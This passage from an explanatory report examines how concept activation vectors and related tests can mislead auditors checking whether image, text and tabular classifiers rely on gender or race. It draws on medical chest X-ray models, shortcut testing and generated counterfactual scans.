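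Repetition doesn't help much when the concept has no real influence. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, point out that *S* is then close to zero, so tiny errors in the vector decide its sign. Adding examples makes the vector more stable, but the sign remains random. They propose replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth one, in which a large positive *S* counts as nearly 1, a large negative *S* as nearly 0, and an *S* near zero as about one half. They also question the usual practice of dividing the examples among many vectors, since one vector trained on all of them is more precise.

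The t-test has another limit, which matters more for gender. The runs change the comparison images but keep the same photographs of women. If most of those women are standing in kitchens, the kitchens affect every run, and the result can be wrong but still highly statistically significant.

The comparison set also affects what the classifier learns. If the tester compares photographs of women with random photographs of cars, dogs and buildings, the classifier may learn to recognise people in general. Kim and colleagues therefore also use *relative* vectors, which compare the concept with a related one. Training the classifier to distinguish women from men removes from the vector what the two sets share, such as faces and bodies.

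### Aprons, ping-pong balls and diseased eyes

Kim and colleagues applied the method to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used networks that sort photographs into categories. Neither gender nor race was among their categories, yet the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". A race concept was also relevant to "ping-pong ball", and its signal was stronger in layers closer to the output. Stock and Cisse had already noticed the association between race and ping-pong balls but had not measured it this way.

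These findings show that the method can reveal associations that nobody set out to teach a network. They don't show whether the apron score would fall if a man were wearing the same apron in the same kitchen. Nobody knew how much these networks actually relied on the concepts, so the scores could only confirm a suspicion.

In the caption experiment, the correct answer was known, and the concept scores matched it much better than the saliency maps did. When the networks relied on the picture of a cab and not on its caption, the picture concept scored high. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions relied more on the picture, and the picture concept's score rose with that reliance.

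A test with planted gender bias gave a more mixed result. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) describes classifiers for doctors and nurses whose training data linked gender to occupation to different degrees. The concept scores rose and fell with the bias, as expected, but did not accurately estimate its size. A tester might use such scores to rank several versions of a model, but not to check whether an effect exceeds a preset limit.

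Kim and colleagues also tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4 using photographs of the retina. At grade 4, the signs doctors look for scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. At grade 1, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2 also scored high, which was consistent with the fact that the network often graded mild cases as moderate. A doctor they consulted wanted the network to give this sign less weight.

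This trial tested diagnostic signs, so it provides no direct evidence that the method can detect reliance on race or sex, a use that people often recommend. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers now use concept activation vectors to screen biomedical models for reliance on patient demographics. A survey, *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images* (2023), recommends the method to medical specialists because they only need to collect examples, not understand the network in depth. A specialist can check each example of a visible sign such as an aneurysm, but nobody can check race this way in a chest X-ray.

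### A perfect score for a colour the network ignored

In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) built a case in which the concept score was plainly wrong. They trained a network to classify the single bar in each image as horizontal or vertical. The bars were red or green, and in the training data 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red.

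The researchers generated the images themselves, so they could change a bar's colour and leave everything else as it was. The network gave the same output for both colours, so it had learned not to rely on colour. Yet the concept score for colour was 1.0, the highest possible.

They repeated the comparison with other mixtures of colours. The third column of the table shows the average change in the network's output when the colour changes. They call this the *causal concept effect*, and it can be at most 1.

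| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Effect of changing the colour | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 10% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

A score of 1.0 could thus mean that the network ignored colour or that it relied on colour heavily. Goyal and colleagues found the same problem with real faces. They trained networks to tell men from women and tested the concept "blonde hair". In one training set, 60% of the women and 40% of the men were blonde. With that set, changing the hair colour with an image generator moved the output by only about 0.05, but the concept score was 0.755.

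Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and class distorted the method's results. For example, suppose the tester takes examples of red and green bars from the 90% dataset, which has equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars. Nine in ten red bars are horizontal, and nine in ten green bars are vertical. Even if the layer contained no information about colour, a classifier could separate the two sets with 90% accuracy by using orientation. The vector labelled "red" would then represent "horizontal", and moving along it would raise the score for "horizontal" on every image.

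If the layer does encode colour, the vector mixes colour and orientation. Suppose neuron 1 is +1 for a horizontal bar and −1 for a vertical one, and neuron 2 is +1 for red and −1 for green. The network ignores colour, so its score for "horizontal" is the value of neuron 1, and the gradient is (1, 0). One common way to compute a concept vector is to subtract the average of the comparison examples from the average of the concept examples. The averages are (0.8, 1) for red bars and (−0.8, −1) for green bars, so the unscaled vector is (1.6, 2). *S* is therefore 1.6 for every image, and the concept score is 1.0.

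In the 60% dataset, the same calculation gives a vector of (0.4, 2) and an *S* of 0.4. The influence of orientation is much weaker, but *S* is still positive for every image, so counting signs again gives 1.0. Real activations are noisier, which may be why the measured score was only 0.76. In the balanced dataset, *S* is exactly zero, so no image counts as positive and the score is 0. That score is ambiguous, because it can also mean that the concept lowers the class score for every image.

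A correlation can mislead the test even if it is absent from the model's training data. Rane and colleagues trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a microscope-lens artefact, so the classifier could not have learned to rely on it. They then added the artefact to the images used for the audit, mostly to those showing melanoma. Scores based on concept activation vectors stayed well above zero and varied unpredictably as the correlation between artefact and melanoma changed. A hospital could similarly conclude that a sound model relies on race if it tested the model on a collection in which most of the Black patients happen to be ill.

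The main remedy is to break the correlation in the examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking the concept examples and the comparison examples from the same class, so that the vector doesn't pick up the class. For a classifier of doctors and nurses, this would mean comparing female doctors with male doctors. The tester can also copy the microscope experiment by giving some audit images a mark the model has never seen, with the mark as frequent in each class as the sensitive attribute. If this mark scores as high as gender, the score for gender is not evidence of reliance.

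### Choosing the examples

Photographs of women usually differ from photographs of men in more than gender. The women may have longer hair, wear different clothes or appear in different places. A classifier can use any of these differences, and the tester will label the resulting vector "female" whichever ones it uses. This may partly explain the apron result. If the women in the examples wore dresses more often than the men, the vector could partly represent dresses, which look a bit like aprons.

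The tester can check the vector by sorting new images by how closely their activations match it. When Kim and colleagues sorted images of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, probably because the people in the CEO examples wore suits and ties. If the top images for "female" mostly show kitchens, the tester should start again with examples that include women in other settings and men in kitchens.

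Another check compares the vector with vectors for things it should not contain. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, tried this on artificial images of coloured shapes. When the only red shapes in the training data were triangles, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more similar. "Red" then scored high for the class "striped triangles", although the network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly and so probably wasn't using colour. A tester could compare "female" in the same way with "long hair", "dress" and "kitchen". High similarity would mean that the score can't separate these concepts, though it wouldn't prove that the result is wrong.

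The comparison images also shape the vector. Nicolson and colleagues examined a melanoma classifier using medical concepts such as "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures". With random skin images for comparison, the concept classifiers reached only 50–65% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the structure raised accuracy to 60–75%. But the vectors for "regular" and "irregular" then became more similar to each other than to most other concepts, probably because they shared a comparison set. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors gave meaningful scores. The scores could still have misled a tester, because they were often consistent across layers and matched what doctors would expect.

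#### Examples from another dataset

A vector that represents a concept well in one collection of images can represent something else in another. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues used two image collections to train two vectors for each of 32 everyday concepts, such as "ceiling" and "box", in the same network. Both sets of vectors recognised their concepts well, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88. But the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was below 0.1, so they were almost at right angles. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections were responsible. Dogs, for example, appeared in 12% of the images in one collection and 0.5% in the other.

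The same difficulty affects gender and race in text. In *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models*, Schröder, Schulz and Hammer trained gender vectors on short biographies. These vectors reached an F1 score of 0.91 on other biographies from the same dataset. Vectors trained on other datasets reached only 0.45 on these biographies. The score of concept bottleneck models, which have to predict named concepts before giving an answer, fell further, from 0.92 to 0.11.

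The transfer failed almost completely for race. Vectors trained on texts that mention racial groups scored 0.08 when used to tell tweets in African American English from tweets in "white" English. Mentioning a group differs from writing in a dialect associated with it, even if both datasets label the concept "race". The tester should therefore specify in the written statement which component of race the examples represent.

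*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) raises a related concern that, in medical imaging, a concept vector built mostly from examples of majority patients may be less meaningful for minority patients whose bodies differ from those in the examples. An audit that uses the vector could then work worst for the people it is meant to protect.

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing examples that resemble the model's training data. The tester can also repeat the test with examples from a second source and check the concept classifier's accuracy separately for each group of patients. If the two sources lead to opposite results, the tester should report both.

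#### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "bathtub" makes sense if the network recognises those objects first and infers the room from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training simple classifiers for the concepts on a network's activations. They measured performance with a version of average precision that makes rare and common categories comparable, with 100% as a perfect score. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes that researchers use them to explain. In a bird dataset, the median was 2.3% for features of the birds and 65.9% for the species. Some explanations of "bathroom" and "kitchen" used only concepts that were harder to learn than the room itself.

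A tester should therefore report the concept classifier's accuracy on examples it wasn't trained on, and compare it with the model's accuracy in predicting the class. If the classifier can barely detect gender in the activations, the vector is probably too poor to test anything. Good accuracy is not enough, however, because a classifier could reach 90% on the coloured bars without any information about colour.

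#### Layers and positions

The tester also has to choose a layer, and different layers can produce opposite results. In one experiment by Nicolson and colleagues, the concept "cross" appeared to raise a class score in one layer and lower it in another, even though the concept classifiers were more than 93% accurate in both. They then checked many combinations of concept and class. In 23% of cases with artificial images and 14% with photographs, at least a quarter of the layers showed an effect in the opposite direction from the rest. *E-TCAV* (2026) also describes this inconsistency between layers. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. When they tested whether a ruler in the image made "melanoma" more likely, two layers with equally accurate concept classifiers produced opposite results, so they drew no conclusion.

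The vector can also encode where the concept appears in the image. Examples with stripes on the left produce a vector for "stripes on the left". In many networks, the tester can map which regions of the image contribute most to the vector. If a hospital's vector for race draws mainly on the corners of the X-rays, where technicians place markers, it has probably picked up a difference between clinics or machines. The hospital should then collect examples of both groups from the same machines.

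### Income tables and abusive comments

Pendyala and Choi (2022), in *Concept-Based Explanations for Tabular Data*, adapted the method to tables in which each row describes a person. The concept is a condition on a column, such as "gender == Female", and the examples are the rows that meet it. They tested a network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year and reported the average of *S* instead of counting its signs.

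The rows have to be realistic. When Pendyala and Choi filled each column with random values, regardless of the other columns, the concept classifiers were unreliable. A made-up row might describe a 19-year-old widow with a doctorate, and the network's training data includes few people like that. Rows from a generative model that had learned how the columns are related gave much the same results as real rows.

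Pendyala and Choi tested five concepts, including "female", "under 25" and "has a doctorate", and the scores followed the same order as the groups' incomes in the training data. They treat this agreement as a sign that the method works. Given the coloured bars example, it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a method that only picked up correlations in the data would produce the same order. Gender is also a column in this table, so a tester could edit the entry directly and see whether the prediction changes.

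They also proposed measuring fairness by the difference between the scores for "female" and "male". When they varied the bias in the training data, this difference shrank along with the gap in how often the network predicted a high income for women and for men. But a network can rely on gender even when those rates are equal, so this comparison can't establish that the measure detects reliance.

Researchers have also used the method on text, to compare classifiers of abusive language. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) studied a concept that combines a protected group with a negative emotion. Sentences that contain both are often abusive, but people also write them to object to abuse or to describe discrimination they have faced. A classifier that flags all of them would silence some of the people it is meant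 to protect.

Nejadgholi and colleagues generated examples by inserting the names of groups, such as women, Muslims and disabled people, into a template with words for anger or disgust. They used the usual concept score and added a second that accounts for the size of *S*. The second score is the sum of the positive values of *S* divided by the number of inputs. In the worked example above, it would be (2.2 + 2.0 + 1.8 + 0.1) ÷ 5 = 1.22, and photograph 4 would contribute almost nothing.

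Nejadgholi and colleagues also ran an independent check with 140 hateful sentences containing the concept and 140 that denounce such hate. At many thresholds, all three classifiers labelled most sentences of both kinds as abusive. One, trained on tweets, was worst at telling the two kinds apart, and the concept scores led to similar conclusions about which classifier relied too heavily on the concept. They recommend the scores for comparing classifiers, but caution that the absolute values may not be definitive.

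### Faithfulness tests in 2026

An explanation is *faithful* if it identifies what influenced the prediction. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested faithfulness by trying to rebuild a model's output from its explanation. They multiplied the strength of each concept in an image by the importance the explanation assigned to it, added up the results, and compared the total with the model's real output. If an explanation leaves out something important, the total should differ from the output.

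They first checked the test by replacing the stated importances with random numbers. The score on their measure got much worse, as it should, while an earlier measure still gave a perfect score because it never used the importances. They then tested seven explanation methods and found none faithful. For estimating age from a face, the best method's reconstruction was off by 3.67 years on average.

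This result suggests that a plausible list of concepts may leave out much of what a model does. If software chooses the concepts and none of them concerns gender, the model may still rely on gender. The result doesn't apply directly to a test for "female", because all seven methods discover their concepts automatically and Kumar and Ahuja examined only the final layer.

Faithfulness can also vary between concepts within one system. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) audited explanations of retinal images and found that their reliability depended strongly on the concept. It was highest for blood vessels in one system and often highest for lesions in another, though some moderate correlations were not statistically significant. So a hospital that has validated a method for lesions still has to validate it for sex or race.

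Rane and colleagues tested sex directly, using brain scans. Their method, ICON, analyzes many concepts at once. It divides the variation in a layer's activations into a share for each concept, a share for the outcome the model predicts, and an unexplained remainder. When two concepts overlap, ICON assigns the shared part to the one more strongly connected to the activations.

One network predicted from a scan whether a person was a binge drinker. Its accuracy was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON gave sex the largest share at the output. Rane and colleagues then retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, and accuracy fell to 53.3%. Most of the network's apparent ability to detect binge drinking had therefore come from sex.

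Another network estimated a person's age from a scan. A *linear probe*, which measures only how well a simple classifier can recover each concept, ranked sex second among the concepts other than age, but ICON gave sex a share of almost zero. Two further checks supported ICON's result. The network's error hardly changed on a test set chosen to be unusual with respect to sex, and a statistical test found no significant link between sex and the prediction after controlling for age and the other concepts.

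ICON's rule for overlapping concepts reduces false alarms, but it could hide real reliance. If a network uses both sex and body size, and body size has the stronger connection, ICON gives body size everything the two share, so sex may look unimportant. Rane and colleagues recommend following up ICON's results with targeted tests. For a sensitive attribute, testers should follow up low scores as well as high ones.

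## Testing whether medical image models use the race and sex they encode

Because nobody can check examples of race in a chest X-ray by eye, researchers have tried several tests other than concept activation vectors. They have mainly used two public collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from Boston.

### How well networks recognise race

Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict whether patients had reported being Asian, Black or White. On chest X-rays, the AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 for the collection used for training, and between 0.91 and 0.98 for other collections. For other types of scan, they compared only Black and White patients, and the AUC was 0.96 for chest CT, 0.91 for neck X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms.

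They then tested some obvious explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Predict race from density and age | 0.61 |
| Different diseases | Predict race from the disease labels alone | At most 0.61 |
| All of these patient traits together | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body build | 0.65 |
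| Bone density | Cut off the brightest pixels, then train on the images | 0.94 to 0.96 |

The first four results are too low to explain the networks' performance. The last one is high, so the networks could predict race without the bright bone pixels, although some bone tissue may have remained visible. When the researchers divided each X-ray into nine squares, the networks could usually predict race almost as well from a single square as from the whole image. They could even predict race from images so heavily filtered that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

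The result was less clear when the researchers trained on images with an equal distribution of diseases, which gave an AUC of 0.75. Disease may contribute more than the labels suggest, or balancing may have left too few images to learn from. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features could be partly responsible.

The earlier version of the paper, by Banerjee and colleagues, contains the frozen-network test, in which only a new last layer on a disease model is trained to predict race. The AUC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that disease models are likely to pick up racial cues and use them in their decisions. The published paper similarly says that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes. But the study did not measure disparities itself, and this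 claim is an inference from its race-recognition results and other researchers' reports of unequal error rates.

### Why a positive result is not enough

Glocker and colleagues argue that the frozen-network test can't support this conclusion. In their example, a network learns to tell blue from orange in images of crosses and circles, and a tester then retrains its last layer to tell the crosses from the circles. There are three possible situations.

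If colour depends only on a point's horizontal position and shape only on its vertical position, the network needs only the horizontal position to predict colour. The new layer can't recover the shape, so the test is negative.

If nearly all blue points are crosses and nearly all orange points are circles, one line separates both the colours and the shapes. The test is then positive, and we can't separate the network's colour prediction from shape.

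The test is also positive if both tasks use the same two coordinates but combine them differently. For example, a point might be blue when *x*₁ + *x*₂ is above zero and a cross when *x*₁ − *x*₂ is above zero.

| Point (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Colour and shape | Colour score, *x*₁ + *x*₂ | Shape score, *x*₁ − *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | Blue cross | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 3) | Blue circle | 4 | −2 |
| (−1, −3) | Orange cross | −4 | 2 |
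| (−3, −1) | Orange circle | −4 | −2 |

The new layer can compute the shape score and classify every shape correctly. But the colour score is 4 for both blue points and −4 for both orange points, so it doesn't depend on shape. If colour stands for disease and shape for race, this model encodes race perfectly but doesn't use it to predict disease.

A negative result is more informative. The disease layer and the new race layer both compute a weighted sum of the activations, so if no weighted sum can separate the racial groups, the disease score can't either. Encoding race is therefore necessary for relying on it, but not sufficient. Glocker and colleagues compare the frozen-network test to a medical test that catches every case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

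### What the frozen-network test finds in untrained networks

Glocker and colleagues used 127,118 scans from CheXpert and 183,207 from MIMIC-CXR to estimate how often the test gives a false alarm. They applied the frozen-network test to a network they had trained to detect 14 conditions, and to three others for comparison, one trained only on scans of White patients, one trained on ImageNet (a collection of everyday photographs), and one with random weights. The table shows the AUCs for race on CheXpert.

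| Frozen network | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The network trained on photographs had never seen an X-ray, so it can't have learned to use race in diagnosis, yet its result was almost the same as the disease model's. The untrained network, which had random weights, also preserved some of the signal. For sex, the AUC was above 0.90 for every network except the untrained one. A hospital that gets an AUC of 0.78 for race from its own disease model has learned little about that model, because an unrelated network would give almost the same result.

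Glocker and colleagues also trained a *multitask* network, which predicts disease, sex and race from the same activations. If race helped detect disease, training on race labels too might improve detection, but the AUC for disease hardly changed. That could also happen if the ordinary disease model already used race fully. But then it should encode race about as strongly as the multitask network does, and its AUC for race was about 0.17 lower.

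Finally, they analyzed the activations with *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. In the ordinary disease model, the main direction separated ill from healthy patients, and race and sex showed no visible pattern along it. In the multitask network, the main direction mostly reflected sex, the second disease, and the third and fourth race. Race was therefore largely separate from disease even in a network trained to encode race.

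Statistical tests were less reassuring, because the ordinary model's scores for *pleural effusion* (fluid around the lungs) still differed between Black and White patients after the researchers balanced age and disease. They found no strong evidence that the model used race, but could not exclude a weak effect.

### Gaps that come from the test set

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* contributed to the concern about race in these models by showing that they wrongly labeled ill patients as healthy more often in several groups, including Black patients. Glocker and colleagues removed most of one such gap on MIMIC-CXR by resampling the test set, and got a clearer result on CheXpert.

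The false positive rate for "no finding" was 23% for Black patients when the overall rate was again set at 20%. *Resampling* draws scans at random, allowing repeats, so that the racial groups match in size, age and disease prevalence. It reduced the rate for Black patients to 20%.

Age alone can create such a gap. Suppose a model wrongly returns "no finding" for 28% of ill patients under 60 and 14% of older ones, whatever their race. If 60% of ill Black patients and 40% of ill White patients are under 60, the false positive rates are 22.4% for Black patients and 19.6% for White patients. If half of each group is under 60, both rates are 21%. In the actual CheXpert data, Black patients were five to eight years younger on average, and the model's outputs for younger patients tended towards "no finding".

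Changing the training data made little difference to the gap. A model trained on MIMIC-CXR also had a false positive rate of 23% for Black patients on CheXpert. Glocker and colleagues take this as a sign that the test set caused the gap, although the models could have learned the same association from both datasets.

The 23% is therefore not evidence that the model relied on race. The hospital may still need to act, because the age differences exist among its actual patients and a larger share of the ill Black patients will be sent home. But retraining the model to ignore race may not help them.

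For pleural effusion, by contrast, the gap did not shrink after resampling. The model detected 71% of effusions in Black patients and 77% in White patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% after. The model may have relied on race, or effusions may have been harder to see in some patients. The labels could also be wrong. If doctors had missed more effusions in one group, the balanced test set would still contain their mistakes.

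### Pooled hospitals and shared thresholds

Combining data from different hospitals can also create gaps between groups. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models built on nine public *image encoders*, networks that turn an image into activations for other models to use. One model for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, gave false alarms for 34% of X-rays from Asian patients and 11% of those from Hispanic patients. But all the Hispanic patients came from the MIMIC-CXR dataset and most of the Asian patients from CheXpert, so part of this difference could come from differences between hospitals.

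When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled the hospitals' data, the AUC for disease differed significantly between racial groups in 40 of the 117 models, but it did so in none when they analyzed each hospital separately. False positive rates still differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other, with median gaps of 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the condition. When they also held age and the direction of the X-ray beam fixed, a significant gap remained in 88 models.

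The models ranked ill patients above healthy ones about equally well in each group, but the shared threshold suited some groups better than others. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold before retraining a model. Their test could have missed moderate differences in ranking, because in MIMIC-CXR it would typically detect only AUC gaps above about 0.08.

A model can rely on race and still rank patients equally well in each group. Suppose a model gives two healthy patients scores of 0.2 and 0.4 and two ill patients 0.5 and 0.7, with a threshold of 0.45, but adds 0.2 to every Black patient's score. Four Black patients with the same images would get 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The AUC is 1 in both groups, but one of the two healthy Black patients gets a false alarm. The model's error rates follow the pattern that Lotfinia and colleagues found.

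The same pattern appeared when they used an encoder with random weights, so a gap can arise even if the encoder has learned nothing about race. But Glocker and colleagues showed that such an encoder preserves some racial information, which the disease classifier on top could still have used.

Some encoders are *foundation models*, large networks that developers train on many images and others adapt to particular tasks. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, examined one trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. They compared racial groups and sexes along the three directions most related to disease. Ten of 12 comparisons showed significant differences, compared with four of 12 for an ordinary disease model. Disease detectors built on the foundation model were less accurate overall, and their performance on effusions was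 about 11% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. Group differences in both disease directions and error rates are more worrying than encoding alone, but the researchers didn't change the racial information to see whether the errors changed.

### How the image was taken

*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links part of the race signal to how hospitals take X-rays. For example, the beam can pass through the chest in either direction, and staff often use the front-to-back view for patients too ill to stand. If one racial group has more front-to-back images, a network can use the view to help predict race. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, the study reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting a separate threshold for each view, which a hospital can do without giving the model anyone's race.

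Gichoya and colleagues found that networks could still recognise race when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. Differences in equipment are therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, but view and exposure can still vary between patients at the same hospital. If a model responds to such differences, its output may differ between racial groups even though it isn't responding to anything in patients' bodies. In that case, standardising the images might work better than trying to remove race from the model.

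Tissue slides raise a similar problem. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for finding misleading cues in medical images, cites work showing that pathology models can rely on where a slide came from. If one hospital treats mostly Black patients and sends all its slides to one laboratory, that laboratory's stain could become a proxy for race. An auditor would need to compare patients whose slides came from the same laboratory.

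Editing the images can weaken the race signal, but doesn't always reduce performance differences between racial groups. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) used CheXpert images to test models trained on MIMIC-CXR. Blanking out everything except the lungs lowered the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.566 and the AUC for disease from 0.742 to 0.696, but the average difference in disease AUC between racial groups stayed at about 0.08. Cropping the image around the lungs reduced the race signal less, but hardly affected diagnosis and narrowed the difference to 0.068. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering the training images both made race harder to detect and improved fairness.

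### Varying how strongly a model encodes race

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that directly changes a model's encoding of a sensitive attribute. It defines *shortcut learning* as an effect of a sensitive attribute that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. This definition leaves room for models to use attributes that can be medically relevant, such as age.

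1. Add an output to the disease model that predicts the attribute.
2. Train many versions of the model. In some, use the gradient from the new output to make the shared layers encode the attribute more strongly. In others, reverse the gradient so that they encode it less.
3. Freeze each version and measure how well a new layer can predict the attribute.
4. Measure how much the disease error rates vary with the attribute.
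5. Check whether versions that encode the attribute more strongly also have larger gaps in error rates.

They trained five versions with each of 25 gradient settings. In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding went with larger gaps.

| Condition and attribute | Training data | Correlation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age | Original | 0.22 | Yes |
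| Effusion and age | Altered to link age and effusion more strongly | 0.67 | Yes |
| Effusion and age | Balanced by age | −0.12 | No |
| Enlarged heart and race | Original | 0.47 | Yes |
| Acne and age | Original | 0.18 | No |

The altered datasets provide a check on the method, which found a strong effect where the researchers had strengthened the link and none where they had removed it. They also show that encoding an attribute is, on its own, weak evidence that a model uses it. Among models that could predict age with an average error of about nine years, performance varied by 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on data with the strengthened link.

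For enlarged hearts, the racial gap in errors changed when the researchers changed the encoding, which is direct evidence about race. Some versions were fairer than the original model and just as accurate. For acne, the model encoded age strongly and performed worse for older patients, but weakening the encoding did not reliably help. Brown and colleagues suggest that acne may look different in older patients or that the labels may be less accurate. The acne result was close to statistical significance, so age may still have a small effect.

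Shortcut testing requires the training data and enough computing power to train dozens of models, so a hospital that buys a finished product usually can't run it. It tests a way of training rather than a single model, and it doesn't measure how large the shortcut is. It can also miss reliance that changes individual predictions without changing the gaps between groups.

### Whether a correction survives a change of hospital

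Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on five other collections. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups, with a correlation of 0.71 for race and effusion. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts, but this evidence is weaker than evidence from shortcut testing because the models also differed in training method and settings.

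The correlation is compatible with the argument that encoding is weak evidence of reliance, because these models shared the same training data. Brown and colleagues found that when the training data changed, the same amount of encoding could go with a small gap or a large one. An auditor can therefore use encoding to choose among versions of one model, but shouldn't use it to judge a single model or to compare models trained on different data.

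On MIMIC-CXR, uncorrected models had a 20-point gap between the youngest and oldest adults in how often they missed an enlarged heart. Some correction methods closed this gap with little loss of accuracy, but closing gaps sometimes made the models' probabilities less reliable. For example, a predicted risk of 30% might match the observed rate in one group but not in another.

Fairness often failed to carry over to other hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of condition and attribute, models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three others they tended to be only slightly fairer. A "no finding" model trained on CheXpert had almost no gap between men and women there, but on MIMIC-CXR it wrongly labelled ill women healthy 3.2 percentage points more often than ill men. This error rate was higher on MIMIC-CXR than on CheXpert by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for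 men.

A hospital choosing among models usually can't tell how each will perform on its own patients. Yang and colleagues found that picking the model that encoded the attribute least led to smaller gaps between groups elsewhere than picking the one with the smallest gap on MIMIC-CXR. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) instead added generated images of under-represented groups and conditions to the training data, and report in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* that this improved fairness in new settings.

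### Generated counterfactual scans

A more direct test would show the model two X-rays of the same patient that differ only in race. No such pair exists, so researchers generate one. In *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025) compress an X-ray into a short code and train a network to remove information about race from the code. They then generate Asian, Black and White versions of the image from the same code, give all three to a diagnostic model, and test whether its predictions differ.

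On artificial data, where the right answer could be calculated, the method flagged 96.1% of clearly biased models and 22.0% of models with little or no bias. On CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, it flagged about 96% of strongly biased models and 15% of the least biased ones. It was more reliable than comparing how often models gave each group a positive result.

The results on real X-rays are weaker evidence than they appear. Nobody knew how much the diagnostic models depended on race, so Ma and colleagues estimated it with codes from their own image generator. An error in the generator could therefore affect both the test and the standard used to judge it. The "least biased" group also included models that could respond to race in up to a fifth of cases, so some apparent false positives may have been correct.

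False alarms matter most when strong bias is rare. If 10 of 100 models were strongly biased, a method with these rates would flag nearly all 10, plus about 14 of the other 90. More than half of the flags would be false alarms.

A larger problem is that the generated images may differ in more than race. A race classifier classified 89% to 94% of them as the intended race, which shows that the race signal changed but not that everything else stayed the same. In the CheXpert sample that Glocker and colleagues used, 41% of scans from White patients and 33% from Black patients showed effusions. A generator could learn this association and remove some of the effusion when it turns a White patient's X-ray into a Black patient's. The score of a model that used only the effusion would then change, and the test would wrongly indicate that the model relies on race.

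*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) describes this problem in photographs of faces, where editing sex can also alter unrelated features. The researchers asked people to check whether details such as hair colour had stayed the same. A radiologist could check that the fluid is still there, but can't check whether the generator has changed race correctly.

Newer generators use a *causal graph*, a diagram of which factors affect which others, but researchers have to assume what goes into it. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) treats scanner type and recorded sex as unlinked influences on the image. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) includes sex, race, age and disease, but not the scanner. In that work, one version of the generator was better at changing race and another at changing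 disease. An auditor testing for reliance on race needs both abilities, since the race has to change while the disease stays the same.

*Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) offers a useful way to check such a test, which is to see whether it detects bias planted in a classifier. The researchers generated 16 versions of each patient's X-ray, covering both sexes and eight ages. They trained biased classifiers by dropping 80% to 95% of ill men and healthy women from the training data. If a test misses planted bias, its failure to find bias in a real product is weak evidence that the product is unbiased.

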